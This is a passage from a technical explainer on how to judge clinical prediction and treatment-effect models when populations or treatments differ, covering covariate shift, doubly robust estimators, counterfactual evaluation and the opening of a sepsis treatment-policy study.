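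A good AUC at one hospital does not give another hospital a usable threshold. If Michigan had adopted Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases, possibly far fewer. All four systems had tuned the model first, so the results do not show how it performs without tuning. The analysis also left out 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the system, because those patients met the criteria within an hour of arriving and before a blood count was available. Epic advises against relying on the scores in that situation.

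Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the untuned second version of a sepsis prediction model on 31,951 stays at three hospitals near Boston, with the alerts switched off. The usual method, which uses one score per stay, gave an AUC of 0.86. That score is the highest in the eight hours before onset for patients with sepsis, and the highest in the whole stay for everyone else. When they instead measured, hour by hour through each stay, how well the recent scores predicted sepsis in the next eight hours, the AUC was 0.62.

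Tuttle and colleagues argue that the usual method overestimates performance. It ignores false alarms that come long before a patient develops sepsis. Patients without sepsis also had a median stay of 4.7 hours, which left little time for a false alarm. Hospitals often mute alerts for some hours after one fires, and when the researchers simulated this, the AUC fell to 0.53. Two hospitals that want to compare their results need to agree on these choices before they consider how their patients differ.

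### When the outcomes are years away

A hospital can test a sepsis model on its own patients fairly quickly. Michigan's data in the 2026 study, for example, covered four months. But a model that predicts lung cancer within six years takes at least six years to test that way. Until then, the hospital has its patients' characteristics but not their outcomes, and the only known outcomes are from patients elsewhere.

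Steingrimsson, Gatsonis and Dahabreh (2021), in *Transporting a prediction model for use in a new target population*, set out what a hospital in this position can learn. Let x stand for the recorded characteristics of a patient, which can include more than the risk model uses, and let L be the model's loss. They assume overlap and covariate shift, so patients with the same x have the same distribution of outcomes in the source and the target. Write h(x) for the average loss among source patients with characteristics x. Then

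target risk = average over target patients of (expected loss in the target, given x)

= average over target patients of h(x)

The first line only groups the target patients by their characteristics. The second line replaces each group's unknown loss with the loss of similar source patients. The equal-outcomes assumption allows this replacement, and overlap guarantees that such patients exist. The source data determine h(x), and the hospital's own records determine how common each x is, so the target risk is identified.

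The adjustment does not require the risk model to be accurate, because h(x) measures the model's error for each kind of patient. Even a good model needs the adjustment. In one simulation, Steingrimsson and colleagues made outcomes noisier at high values of x and made high values more common in the target population. A prediction model with the correct formula had a mean squared error of 22.5 in the source population and 45.8 in the target. Reweighting the source data also gave an estimate of 45.8.

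A characteristic is a prediction error modifier if the model's error varies with it. The error measured in the source population is a poor estimate of the error in the new population only when such characteristics are distributed differently in the two. For example, if a model is equally accurate for men and women, a hospital with more women does not need to adjust the estimate for sex alone.

The whole distribution of outcomes at each x must match, not only the average. If patients with the same x have the same average blood pressure in both hospitals but the readings vary more in one, the squared error will be larger there. For a yes-or-no outcome, an equal rate at each x is enough.

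### Three estimators of the target error

*Robust Estimation of Loss-Based Measures of Model Performance under Covariate Shift* (Morrison, Gatsonis and colleagues, 2022) compares three ways of turning this result into an estimate. Let n be the number of target patients, and let p(x) be the probability that a patient with characteristics x in the pooled source and target data comes from the source. The odds of coming from the target are o(x) = (1 − p(x)) / p(x). A hat marks an estimated quantity.

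Outcome model: (1/n) · Σ ĥ(xᵢ), over target patients

Weighting: (1/n) · Σ ô(xᵢ) · Lᵢ, over source patients

Doubly robust: (1/n) · [ Σ ĥ(xᵢ) over target patients + Σ ô(xᵢ) · (Lᵢ − ĥ(xᵢ)) over source patients ]

The outcome-model estimate predicts the loss for each target patient and averages the predictions. The weighting estimate is the importance-weighted source error from the first section. The doubly robust estimate corrects the outcome model's predictions using the weighted source patients. It has the same structure as the difference estimator for surveys, except that the analyst must estimate the weights.

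The two-type example from the first section illustrates the correction. The model errs on 5% of type A patients and 40% of type B. Suppose there are 10,000 source patients, 90% of them type A, and 1,000 target patients, 20% of them type A. In the stable world, where each type's error rate is the same in both populations, the true target error is 33%. The odds that a patient comes from the target rather than the source are 200/9,000, or about 0.022, for type A and 800/1,000, or 0.8, for type B.

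Suppose the analyst's outcome model ignores type and predicts the overall source error of 8.5% for everyone, so the estimate before correction is 8.5%. Among the source patients, the outcome model predicted 765 errors for type A and 85 for type B, but the actual counts were 450 and 400. The correction is (0.022 × (−315) + 0.8 × 315) / 1,000, or 24.5 percentage points, which brings the estimate to exactly 33%.

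If the outcome model is right, the real and predicted losses match within each type, so the correction is zero even if the weights are wrong. If the outcome model and the weights both ignore type, the method fails.

| Doubly robust estimate | Correct weights | Weights that ignore type |
|---|---|---|
| Correct outcome model | 33% | 33% |
| Outcome model that ignores type | 33% | 8.5% |

In large samples, the bias of the doubly robust estimate is the source average of

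(error in the weight) × (true loss at x − predicted loss at x)

with the weights scaled to average 1 when they are correct. The product is zero if either factor is zero. It also helps when both models are slightly wrong. Flexible machine learning methods usually need a lot of data, and their errors may shrink only in proportion to, say, n^(−1/4), which is 0.1 for 10,000 patients. The weighting and outcome-model estimates inherit that slow rate, so the usual confidence intervals are not valid for them. In the doubly robust estimate the two errors are multiplied together, which gives 0.01, the same order as ordinary sampling error.

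Morrison and colleagues checked this with simulated data in which both the outcome and the chance of being in the source depended on the squares of three characteristics. The unadjusted source error was 12% below the true value. The doubly robust estimate remained unbiased when they left the squares out of one of the two models, but every estimate was biased when they left them out of both. Fitting flexible curves for both models reduced the bias to about 1%.

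None of this protects against a wrong equal-outcomes assumption, because that assumption concerns data the analyst does not have. "Doubly robust" refers to mistakes in describing the available data. In the changed world of the first section, the true target error is 49%, but all three estimators still give 33%, even with both models correct.

### Estimating weights with a classifier

Analysts usually estimate p(x) with a source-versus-target classifier like the one in the first section, and the simplest choice is a logistic regression. Training the classifier doesn't require outcomes, so the hospital can supply all the necessary data.

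Neither hospital has to know what fraction of its population it sampled. If the source contributes ten times as many patients as the target, the odds for every patient are a tenth of the true importance weight. The estimators divide by the number of target patients instead of the number of source patients, which cancels the factor of ten.

A medical record can contain hundreds of variables. One resulting problem is that nobody knows the right formula for p(x). An analyst who leaves out a nonlinear term or an interaction gets the wrong weights, and Morrison and colleagues note that medical knowledge is rarely detailed enough to determine which terms the formula needs.

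A classifier with enough variables can often tell the two hospitals apart almost perfectly, which means that few source patients resemble the target patients, and those few get enormous weights. The bell-curve formula from the previous section shows how quickly this problem grows with the number of variables. Suppose the two populations differ by half a standard deviation on each of several independent characteristics. With one such characteristic, 10,000 source patients provide about as much information as 7,800 target patients. That number falls to about 820 with ten characteristics and 67 with twenty. A table comparing the hospitals one variable at a time would not look alarming, because each difference is modest.

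Clipping the largest weights reduces the variance of the estimate but adds some bias. The analyst can also improve overlap by leaving variables out of x. If the hospitals use different brands of blood analyser, the brand identifies the hospital and destroys overlap, but it probably doesn't help predict who will get cancer. If so, dropping it does no harm. Dropping smoking history would improve overlap too, but patients with the same remaining characteristics could then have different cancer rates in the two hospitals. Adding variables to x makes the equal-outcomes assumption more believable but overlap less so.

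### A lung cancer model outside its trials

In *Interpretable meta-analysis of model or marker performance*, Steingrimsson, Wen and colleagues (2024) applied the three estimators to a model that predicts whether a current or former smoker will be diagnosed with lung cancer within six years. They fitted the model to data from half of the 22,920 people they used from the National Lung Screening Trial. The source data for testing came from the other half and from 17,639 people in a second screening trial.

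The target population was everyone in the US who met the first trial's entry rules, which required people to be 55 to 74 years old, to have smoked heavily, and to either still smoke or have quit within the past 15 years. The researchers represented this population with 219 people from the 2003–2004 round of NHANES, the US health survey, and applied its survey weights. NHANES did not follow them up, so nobody knows which of them got lung cancer.

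The survey respondents were less healthy than the people in the trials. About 20% had diabetes, compared with 9% in the trials, and 28% had a history of heart disease, compared with 12% to 13%. They had also smoked for longer. In the table, sensitivity is the share of people with cancer that the model flags, and specificity is the share of people without cancer that it does not flag. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is 1 or 0, so lower is better.

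| Measure | Trials, unadjusted | Outcome model | Weighting | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Sensitivity | 61% | 84% | 83% | 84% |
| Specificity | 67% | 41% | 40% | 41% |
| Brier score | 0.054 | 0.084 | 0.072 | 0.082 |

The AUC hardly changes between the trials and the public, but the same cutoff would flag 59% of the people without cancer instead of 33%. Someone who looked only at the AUC would miss this increase. It probably happens because longer smoking and poorer health raise most people's predicted risk, so more of them pass the cutoff whether or not they will get cancer. A screening programme that planned its scanner capacity from the trial figures would have far too little.

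The Brier score tends to rise as a rare outcome becomes more common. The doubly robust figures imply that about 8% of the target population would get a diagnosis within six years, compared with about 5% in the trials, so the higher Brier score does not mean that the model ranks people less well.

The three estimates agree fairly well, which suggests that the form of the two fitted models did not matter much. But all three assume that people with the same recorded characteristics have the same cancer risk inside and outside the trials, so their agreement is not evidence for that assumption. Trial volunteers may differ from other people in unrecorded ways that affect their risk, in which case all three estimates would be wrong.

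In an earlier analysis with a similar model and the other arm of the same trial, Morrison and colleagues estimated target Brier scores of 0.049 to 0.052. The standard error was 0.0075 for weighting, 0.0067 for the doubly robust estimate and 0.0049 for the outcome model. The outcome model is the most precise, but it has no correction if its predictions are wrong. The researchers also split the trial's own data into an artificial source and target, with outcomes known in both. All three estimates came close to the error measured directly from the target outcomes. Because the split was designed to make the equal-outcomes assumption hold, this checked the estimators but not the assumption.

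### What the hospital's records cannot test

The hospital can partly check overlap from its own records, but it cannot check the equal-outcomes assumption without outcomes from its own patients.

Steingrimsson and colleagues point out that, with data from several trials, an analyst can partly check the assumptions by using each trial separately to estimate the model's performance in the target population. If the estimates differ by more than chance would explain, at least one assumption is wrong, though the data do not show which. Even if the estimates agree, the trials may all differ from the target population in the same way, for example by enrolling only volunteers.

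When clinicians use the risk figures for a marker, such as a gene mutation, unchanged in a new population, they assume, often without saying so, that people with the same marker result have the same risk everywhere. The common correction for a population where the disease is more frequent assumes instead that the marker's sensitivity and specificity stay the same, an assumption known as label shift. Sadatsafavi, Pereira and Chen (2025) show in *Transportability of Prognostic Markers* that both assumptions can fail at once.

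In one example, 75% of people with the marker and 37.5% of people without it get the disease in the source population. In the target population, the marker and the other causes of the disease are all more common, and the true risks are 80% and 53%. Using the source risks unchanged would underestimate the risk for both groups. Correcting them for disease frequency gives 85% and 53%, which is right for people without the marker but too high for those with it. The source risks would be right if the populations differed only in how common the marker was, but that is rarely plausible for a disease with many causes.

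Differences in treatment can also break the assumption. If the new hospital treats high-risk patients earlier, similar patients will have different outcomes there. Estimating a model's performance under a changed treatment requires further assumptions.

### Varying the assumption

Since the data cannot settle the question, Steingrimsson, Robertson and Dahabreh (2023), in *Sensitivity analysis for studies transporting prediction models*, suggest reporting how the estimate changes as the assumption becomes more wrong. They describe the violation with a single number, η. For a yes-or-no outcome,

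odds of the outcome in the target, given x = e^η × odds in the source, given x

When η is 0, target and source patients with the same recorded characteristics have the same odds of the outcome, and the earlier methods apply. When η is 0.69, the target patients' odds are twice as high, and when η is −0.69, they are half as high.

For any chosen η, the target error is identified again. Let g(x) be the outcome rate among source patients with characteristics x, and let L₁ and L₀ be the model's loss if the outcome does or does not occur. The expected loss for a target patient is then

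b(x) = [ e^η · g(x) · L₁ + (1 − g(x)) · L₀ ] / [ e^η · g(x) + 1 − g(x) ]

and the target error is the average of b(x) over the hospital's patients. The researchers add a weighted correction, as in the doubly robust estimate, but some of the protection is gone. Once η differs from 0, their main version needs a correct model of g(x), because g(x) also appears in the correction. It still tolerates wrong weights.

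The analyst cannot estimate η from this design, however much data is collected, and so needs another way to choose a range. Steingrimsson and colleagues use the overall rate of the outcome, which a hospital may know roughly from a disease registry or published figures. Each possible rate corresponds to one value of η, the one that makes the average predicted rate among the target patients equal to it.

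The researchers tried this on the Coronary Artery Surgery Study, which began in the 1970s. Some patients had agreed to be assigned a treatment at random, and others had declined and joined an observational study. The source population was 430 patients from the observational part who had surgery. The target population was the surgery patients in the randomised part, for whom the researchers used only the recorded characteristics. They fitted a model to about half of the source patients to predict death within ten years, and tested it on the rest.

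In the source, 18.6% of patients died within ten years. The researchers let the target's death rate range from half of that (9.3%) to double (37.2%). This gave values of η from −0.95 to 1.25, so the odds of death in the target were about 0.4 to 3.5 times those of similar patients in the source. The estimated Brier score ranged from 0.11 to 0.27.

Much of this wide range comes from differences in the death rate. A forecast of 18.6% for every patient would score 0.09 at the lowest death rate and 0.27 at the highest. A hospital that knew its death rate to within a few percentage points could report a much narrower range.

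In the two-type example, a hospital could correct nearly all of the shortfall in its error estimate using one outside figure and no labelled patients of its own. In the changed world, 33% of target cases are yes, while the source label rule would give 49%. A hospital that knew the true share was 33% would solve for η and get about −0.78. Its estimate of the model's error would then rise from 33% to 48%, close to the true error of 49%.

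This works because the real change was close to the kind that η describes, which multiplies every patient's odds by the same factor. Suppose instead that the share of yes cases rises from 5% to 45% among type A patients and falls from 60% to 50% among type B. The overall rate stays at 49%, so the hospital would conclude that η is 0 and report an error of 33%, when the true error would again be 49%.

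## Predicting outcomes under a treatment that was not given

Doctors often need a prediction about a decision they have not made yet, such as a patient's risk if left untreated. A hospital that tests a risk model on its own patients need not account for how they differ from another hospital's, but its records show what happens without treatment only for the patients whom doctors left untreated.

Statisticians describe the problem in terms of potential outcomes. Each patient has two, Y(1) with treatment and Y(0) without it. The records contain Y(1) for treated patients and Y(0) for untreated ones. Each patient's other outcome is called the counterfactual outcome, and nobody observes it.

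An ordinary risk model predicts what happens under usual care, where doctors treat some patients and not others. If doctors treat nearly all severe cases and the treatment works, severe patients will have good recorded outcomes, and the model may predict a low risk for them. That prediction can be accurate under usual care, but using it to decide who can go without treatment could be dangerous.

### A random test set from the wrong distribution

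Suppose a model predicts whether each of 1,000 patients, 500 mild and 500 severe, would recover without treatment. Doctors leave 450 of the mild patients and 50 of the severe ones untreated.

| | Mild | Severe | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Untreated | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Model right, among the untreated | 405 | 30 | 435 |
| Accuracy among the untreated | 90% | 60% | 87% |
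| Accuracy if nobody were treated | 90% | 60% | 75% |

If the hospital sets aside a random fifth of its records as a test set, it can score the model only on the untreated patients in that fifth. They are an i.i.d. sample of untreated patients, nine tenths of whom are mild, so the test accuracy will be close to 87%. But the hospital wants the accuracy for all its patients, which is 75%. Drawing the test set at random does not help, because untreated outcomes exist only for the patients the doctors chose not to treat.

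Weights can correct this, as they did for surveys and advertising logs. The propensity for no treatment is 0.9 for mild patients and 0.1 for severe ones. Dividing the number of correct predictions in each group by that group's propensity gives 405/0.9 + 30/0.1 = 750 correct predictions per 1,000 patients, or 75%.

The calculation uses the 50 untreated severe patients to represent all 500. This requires ignorability, meaning that among patients with the same recorded characteristics, the decision to treat is unrelated to the potential outcomes. Johansson, Shalit and colleagues (2020), in *Generalization Bounds and Representation Learning for Estimation of Potential Outcomes*, point out that predicting counterfactual outcomes under ignorability is mathematically the same problem as predicting labels under covariate shift.

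### A sign that nobody recorded

Suppose half of the severe patients are confused when they arrive. Doctors notice this and treat almost all of the confused patients, but nobody enters the confusion in the record, so it is not among the model's inputs. The model's predictions for these patients are usually wrong.

| Severe patients | Number | Untreated | Model right, among the untreated | Model right if nobody were treated |
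|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not confused | 250 | 40 | 28 | 175 (70%) |
| Confused | 250 | 10 | 2 | 50 (20%) |
| All | 500 | 50 | 30 | 225 (45%) |

The records again include 50 untreated severe patients, 30 of them predicted correctly, so the weighted estimate is still 75%. The true accuracy is now (450 + 225) / 1,000, or 67.5%. This error cannot be detected from the data, even using the treated patients' outcomes, because those are values of Y(1).

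If the hospital had recorded confusion, it could have used propensities of 0.16 and 0.04 within the severe group. The weighted count would then be 28/0.16 + 2/0.04 = 225, which is correct. Whoever tests the model would need the record of confusion, even if the model did not use it.

An analyst who assumes nothing about the treated patients can say only that the accuracy lies between 43.5% and 93.5%. A sensitivity analysis like the one in the previous section can narrow that range by assuming a limit on how much an unrecorded factor could matter.

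### When treatment can start later

Doctors can also start treatment weeks or months after the prediction, often because the patient has got worse. Keogh and van Geloven (2023), in *Prediction under interventions*, extended the weights to this situation for outcomes that can happen at any time, such as death. They cite a review that found 13 studies of predictions under a specified treatment, none of which assessed how well the predictions performed.

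Their method starts from a treatment strategy, such as never treating. It then follows each patient in the test data only for as long as the patient's care matches the strategy, a step called artificial censoring. For example, a patient who starts treatment at the third visit contributes data only up to that visit.

The patients who remain are an unrepresentative group, because those who got worse were more likely to start treatment and drop out. Each remaining patient therefore gets a weight:

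weight at visit k = 1 / (q₀ · q₁ · … · q_k)

Here q_j is the probability that a patient who is still untreated stays untreated at visit j, given the medical history up to then. If those probabilities are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 at the first three visits, their product is 0.36, and the patient counts as 1/0.36, or about 2.8, people. A second weight allows for patients who leave the study for ordinary reasons.

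These weights go into the usual measures of performance. For example, the Brier score becomes

(1/n) · Σ weight · (outcome − predicted risk)²

where the sum covers the patients whose outcome under the strategy is known, and n counts everyone in the test data. For the AUC, each pair of patients gets the product of their two weights. Calibration compares the weighted share of patients who had the event with the average predicted risk.

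### Testing the method where the truth is known

Keogh and van Geloven simulated 1,000 test sets of 3,000 patients with five visits each. About half of the patients started treatment. For each test set, they also simulated what would have happened to the same patients if none had received treatment, which gave the true performance of the model's predictions for untreated patients.

They compared their weighted estimates with the simpler "subset approach", which scores the model on patients who never started treatment. In the table, the observed-to-expected ratio is the share of patients who had the event divided by the average predicted risk, so it should be 1. The scaled Brier score is the improvement over predicting the average risk for everyone, and a negative score means the model does worse than this baseline.

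| Untreated predictions | True value | Weighted | Subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct model: observed-to-expected ratio | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.15 |
| Correct model: AUC | 0.571 | 0.572 | 0.629 |
| Correct model: scaled Brier score | 1.2% | 1.2% | −3.0% |
| Model that overestimates risk: observed-to-expected ratio | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.97 |
| Model that overestimates risk: scaled Brier score | −5.4% | −5.4% | 1.9% |

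The subset approach made the correct model look badly calibrated and the faulty one look almost right. Patients who die before the second visit can never start treatment, so they always stay in the never-treated group, while those who live longer have more chances to start treatment and leave the group. The group therefore contains too many deaths, which happened to offset the faulty model's overestimates. The subset approach was much less biased for predictions under immediate treatment, because in these simulations the treated group was fixed at the first visit, before anyone had died.

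The weighted estimates matched the truth because the simulations satisfied the method's assumptions. Keogh and van Geloven then violated the assumptions one at a time. In one set of simulations with strong treatment effects, they calculated the weights from each patient's condition at the first visit and ignored the later changes that led doctors to start treatment. The observed-to-expected ratio was 0.11 too low and the scaled Brier score was 5 points too low. The error in the Brier score was slightly larger than with the subset approach. In another set, so many patients started treatment that on average only 31 of the 3,000 remained untreated after the last visit, and the AUC was 0.05 too high. Across all the simulations with a violated assumption, the weighted estimates were less biased than the subset approach in 110 of 128 comparisons.

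### Liver transplants

Keogh and van Geloven applied the method to 43,190 people who joined the US waiting list for a liver transplant between 2014 and 2019. They built two models of a patient's risk of dying, or leaving the list because of worsening health, within three years. One model was for the risk with an immediate transplant, and the other was for the risk with no transplant. The average predicted risk was 11.7% with a transplant and 54.1% without one. They kept 30% of the data for testing.

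| | No transplant, weighted | No transplant, subset | Transplant, weighted | Transplant, subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed-to-expected ratio | 0.98 | 1.06 | 1.06 | 1.01 |
| AUC | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Scaled Brier score | 66.8% | 18.2% | 12.0% | 0.5% |

Both approaches suggest that the models are fairly good at predicting who is in danger without a transplant, but poor at predicting who will do badly after one. A doctor could use these predictions to compare candidates when a liver becomes available, but the low AUC after transplant limits how much they help identify who would benefit most.

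Nobody knows the true values here, but the weighted Brier scores look suspicious. If patients' true risk rises with their predicted risk, the scaled Brier score cannot be higher than 2 × AUC − 1. That limit is 56% without a transplant and 10% with one, and the weighted scores exceed both. The weights seem to have distorted the AUC, the scaled Brier score, or both.

The results also depend on the assumption that the registry recorded everything that affects both who gets a transplant and who survives. This is more believable than it would be with data from a single hospital visit, because the registry recorded repeated blood tests, complications and tumour counts. But surgeons may also respond to frailty or other things the registry does not record.

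### A bound on the error nobody can observe

Exact weights can be very large, and without overlap they do not exist. Johansson and colleagues derive a bound that allows other weights. Let f be a model that predicts outcomes without treatment, and let π₀ and π₁ be the shares of patients who are untreated and treated. The model's risk over all patients is

R(f) = π₀ · R₀(f) + π₁ · R₁(f)

R₀ is the factual risk, the model's error on untreated patients, which the hospital can measure. R₁ is the counterfactual risk, the error the model would make on the treated patients if they had gone untreated. In the first example, where doctors decide whom to treat using only recorded severity, R₀ is 13% and R₁ is 37%, for an average of 25%. R₁ is higher because 450 of the 500 treated patients are severe.

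The bound on the counterfactual risk is

R₁(f) ≤ R₀ʷ(f) + B · D

R₀ʷ is the error among untreated patients after reweighting them with any weights that average 1. D measures how much the treated patients differ from the reweighted untreated patients in their recorded characteristics. The analyst chooses a family of functions of those characteristics, and D is the largest difference between the two groups' averages for any function in the family. B is the factor by which the functions must be scaled up for the family to include the model's expected loss.

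In the example, 90% of treated patients are severe, compared with 10% of untreated ones, a difference of 0.8. If the analyst uses no weights and assumes only that the loss is between 0 and 1, the bound is 13% + 80% = 93%, which is valid but not very useful. If the analyst also assumes that the error rates for mild and severe patients differ by at most 30 percentage points, the bound falls to 13% + 0.3 × 80% = 37%, which equals the actual error. The correct weights, 1/9 for mild patients and 9 for severe ones, make the distance zero, and the weighted error is 37% without any assumption about B.

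For a real sample and squared loss, Johansson and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − 2δ

R(f) ≤ weighted error + π₁ · B · D̂ + V · C / n₀^(3/8) + K · (1/√n₀ + 1/√n₁) + σ²

where n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of untreated and treated patients.

| Term | Meaning | Can the analyst observe it? |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted error | Error on untreated patients, with weights π₀ + π₁ · w | Yes |
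| D̂ | Distance between the groups in the sample | Yes |
| B | Limit on how the model's expected loss varies between patients | No, it is an assumption |
| V | Size of the weighted losses, larger when weights are uneven | Partly, because it also involves an average over the whole population |
| C and K | Allowances for the flexibility of the models and for estimating the distance | Yes, once the analyst has chosen δ and the families of functions |
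| σ² | Variation in untreated outcomes that no model could predict | No |

Uneven weights can bring the groups closer together, which lowers D̂, but they raise V. Including a variable that affects treatment but not the outcome increases D̂ without making the predictions worse, so it loosens the bound for no benefit.

The bound does not require overlap, but calculating it from hospital records requires ignorability. In the example with unrecorded confusion, the model's true error on the treated patients is 52%. The analyst would still calculate 37%, because the error rate for untreated severe patients understates the rate for treated ones. Johansson and colleagues note that ignorability cannot be tested from observational data alone.

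Bail decisions are an example of missing overlap. Suppose a court wants to predict whether defendants would return for trial if released. It has outcomes only for the defendants whom judges released, because those in jail have no chance to flee. If judges always detain one group that makes up 20% of defendants, no weights can make the others represent that group. A model that is right for 80% of the others could have an overall accuracy from 64% to 84%. Johansson and colleagues' bound would give a narrower range, but only by assuming a limit on how much the model's error could differ for the detained group. If some judges are more lenient, they release people whom others would detain, which restores some overlap. But judges see how defendants behave in court, so even then the released and detained defendants may differ in ways that are not recorded in the files.

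### Why a trial can rank models of treatment effects

Doctors sometimes want to know how much a treatment would change a patient's outcome. This individual effect is Δ = Y(1) − Y(0), where Y(1) is the patient's outcome with the treatment and Y(0) is the outcome without it. A treatment-effect model g(x) estimates Δ from the patient's characteristics x. Since nobody observes both outcomes for the same person, no test set contains the true values of Δ.

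A randomised trial removes the doctors' choices, but it still shows only one outcome per patient. Expanding the squared error shows what a trial can measure:

average of (Δ − g)² = average of Δ² − 2 · average of (Δ · g) + average of g²

The last term can be computed from the model's predictions alone. For the middle term, suppose the trial treats half of its patients. Let z be 2Y for a treated patient and −2Y for an untreated one. Among patients with the same characteristics, the average of z is the average of Y(1) minus the average of Y(0), which is their average effect, τ(x). The average of z · g(x) over the trial is therefore an unbiased estimate of the average of Δ · g. This again uses the Horvitz-Thompson idea, with a selection probability of one half.

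The first term is the problem. The square of Δ is Y(1)² + Y(0)² − 2 · Y(1) · Y(0), and the product Y(1) · Y(0) requires both outcomes from the same patient. But this term does not depend on the model, so it cancels when two models are compared:

error of g₁ − error of g₂ = average of (g₁² − g₂²) − 2 · average of Δ · (g₁ − g₂)

Suppose half the patients recover in each arm of a large trial, and nothing recorded predicts who. The treatment may do nothing for anyone, or it may cure everyone who would otherwise have stayed ill and harm everyone who would otherwise have recovered. The trial data would look the same in both cases. A model that predicts no effect has a mean squared error of 0 in the first case and 1 in the second. A model that predicts an effect of 0.5 for everyone has an error of 0.25 in the first case and 1.25 in the second. We cannot determine either model's error from the trial,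 but we can determine that the first model's error is lower by 0.25.

*A Relative Error-Based Evaluation Framework of Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Estimators* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) expresses the error against individual effects as the error against τ(x) plus the variation in Δ among patients with the same characteristics. That variation is the same for every model, so both kinds of error rank models in the same order. In principle, a trial identifies the error against τ(x), but estimating that error requires a good estimate of τ(x), which is what the models are meant to produce.

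### Comparing models is easier than scoring them

Gao (2024), in *Trustworthy assessment of heterogeneous treatment effect estimator via analysis of relative error*, recommends estimating the difference between two models' errors, with a confidence interval, instead of estimating each error separately. The difference depends on τ(x) but not on its square, so mistakes in estimating τ(x) affect it less. The interval for the difference is also narrow when the models make similar predictions, whereas the intervals for their separate errors may overlap too much to show which model is better. In one test with deliberately poor estimates of the outcomes and propensities, both an earlier method and Gao's estimator of the separate errors gave negative values for a squared error, which cannot be negative. Only Gao's interval for the difference contained the true value.

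Outside a trial, Gao's method needs good models of both the outcomes and the propensities. Guo and colleagues object that an outcome model fitted to treated patients has to extrapolate to untreated ones, who may be very different. Their version gives valid intervals even if the outcome models are wrong, as long as the propensity model is accurate enough. Both methods assume ignorability.

Even in a trial, the worse model can score better by chance. Suppose 55% of patients recover with treatment and 45% without, and one model correctly predicts an effect of 0.1 while another predicts zero. With 1,000 patients, the calculation above would rank the wrong model first about 13% of the time. First subtracting a rough forecast of each patient's recovery, here 0.5, from every outcome would reduce this to about 6%. *Robust estimation of heterogeneous treatment effects in randomized trials leveraging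 external data* (2025) uses data from outside the trial to improve such forecasts and so make the choice between models less noisy.

The models themselves have done poorly when tested on data from randomised trials. Yu and Sun (2024), in *Do Contemporary Causal Inference Models Capture Real-World Heterogeneity?*, took 12 large randomised datasets, drew training samples in which treatment depended on people's characteristics, as it would in ordinary records, and tested the fitted models on the rest of the randomised data. Across 16 models and 43,200 pairs of training and test sets, 62% of the fitted models had a larger error than predicting no effect for anyone. Two of the 16 models did worse than this baseline almost every time, and the other 14 did worse more than half the time on average.

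Where predicting the same effect for everyone was better than predicting no effect, 80% of the fitted models did worse than that constant prediction. The most successful method, a fairly simple one, fits a single model of the outcome and compares its predictions with and without treatment. It ranked first in about a quarter of the datasets and did worse than predicting no effect in 6%. Yu and Sun used general-purpose settings, so careful tuning for a particular problem might improve the results. But someone without trial data would struggle to tell whether the tuning had worked.

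### How well proxy criteria choose a model

Developers without a trial must choose between models using proxy criteria computed from ordinary records. One kind of criterion fits a second effect model to the held-out data and measures how far each candidate's estimates are from that model's. Another compares candidates with a noisy estimate of each patient's treatment effect, often built by adding a weighted correction to predicted outcomes, as in the doubly robust estimator. The simplest measures only how well a candidate predicts observed outcomes, but a model can do this well and still get the difference between treatments wrong.

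A criterion can also favour candidates that share its assumptions. If a developer scores models by how closely they match a second model, a candidate that makes the same mistakes as the second model will score well.

*Empirical Analysis of Model Selection for Heterogeneous Causal Effect Estimation* (Mahajan, Mitliagkas and colleagues, 2022) compared 34 proxy criteria on 78 datasets, with 415 candidate models for each. A simulation generated the outcomes, so the true effects were known. Criteria with a doubly robust correction did best overall. However, no criterion clearly beat a simpler one, which fits separate outcome models to treated and untreated patients, when automated software tuned those models carefully. How well a criterion is implemented may therefore matter as much as which criterion is chosen.

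More recent evidence raises doubts about judging models by simulated effects. *Real vs. Semi-Simulated* (Panagopoulos, 2026) tested 19 methods on 112 datasets with simulated outcomes and 5 with real ones. Some of its measures used the simulated effects, and others used only outcomes that a company or hospital could observe. One of the observable measures compares treated and untreated people among the fifth with the highest predicted effects. On the datasets with simulated outcomes, the method with the smallest error against the true effects ranked only 13th on average by this measure.

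Some disagreement is reasonable, because the measures assess different things. Adding 1 to every predicted effect can greatly increase a model's error without changing which people it ranks highest. But even the observable measures that depend only on this ranking agreed weakly with one another, with an average rank correlation of 0.36, compared with 0.26 between them and the measures that used true effects. These averages are weak evidence about larger datasets, because 100 of the simulated datasets were versions of a single study of 747 people.

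The results also differed on real data, where none of the three methods that did best against simulated effects ranked among the best. The closest comparison used nearly 14 million advertising records from Criteo, once with the real outcomes and once with simulated outcomes for the same people and treatments. Several methods did well both times, but the best one changed. Panagopoulos acknowledges that real data cannot show which method came closest to the true individual effects. The study is good evidence that the choice of benchmark changes which model ranks first, but weaker evidence about which model a developer should use.

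*From Observational Data to Clinical Recommendations* (2025) suggests choosing models mainly by policy value, the average outcome if doctors followed the model's recommendations. A randomised trial can measure this directly, because it depends only on each patient's outcome under the recommended treatment. In a trial that treats half its patients at random, about half will happen to receive what the model recommends, and their average outcome estimates the policy's value. Policy value is probably what the hospital cares about most, but it does not show whether the predicted effects are accurate, since a predicted benefit of 1% and one of 50% lead to the same recommendation. It is also much harder to measure when doctors make many decisions in a row, because few patients will have received the recommended treatment every time.

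## Judging a sepsis treatment policy from hospital records

Doctors in intensive care have to keep adjusting the treatment of a patient with sepsis. To keep blood flowing to the organs, they give fluids through a drip and vasopressors, which are drugs that tighten the blood vessels. Too much fluid can do harm, and guidelines give little help in balancing the two for a particular patient. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, trained a program to recommend doses of both every four hours, then used old records to estimate how well patients would do if doctors followed it. One patient's record can contain 18 of these decisions in a row, which makes the estimate much harder than it is for a single decision about which ad to show.

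### From records to a policy

The training data came from 17,083 admissions to five intensive care units at a Boston teaching hospital, recorded in the public database MIMIC-III. The researchers cut up to 72 hours of each record into four-hour steps and described each step with 48 variables, such as age, blood pressure and laboratory results. A clustering algorithm sorted the steps into 750 groups, called states. Each of the two treatments had five dose levels, including zero, so there were 25 possible actions.

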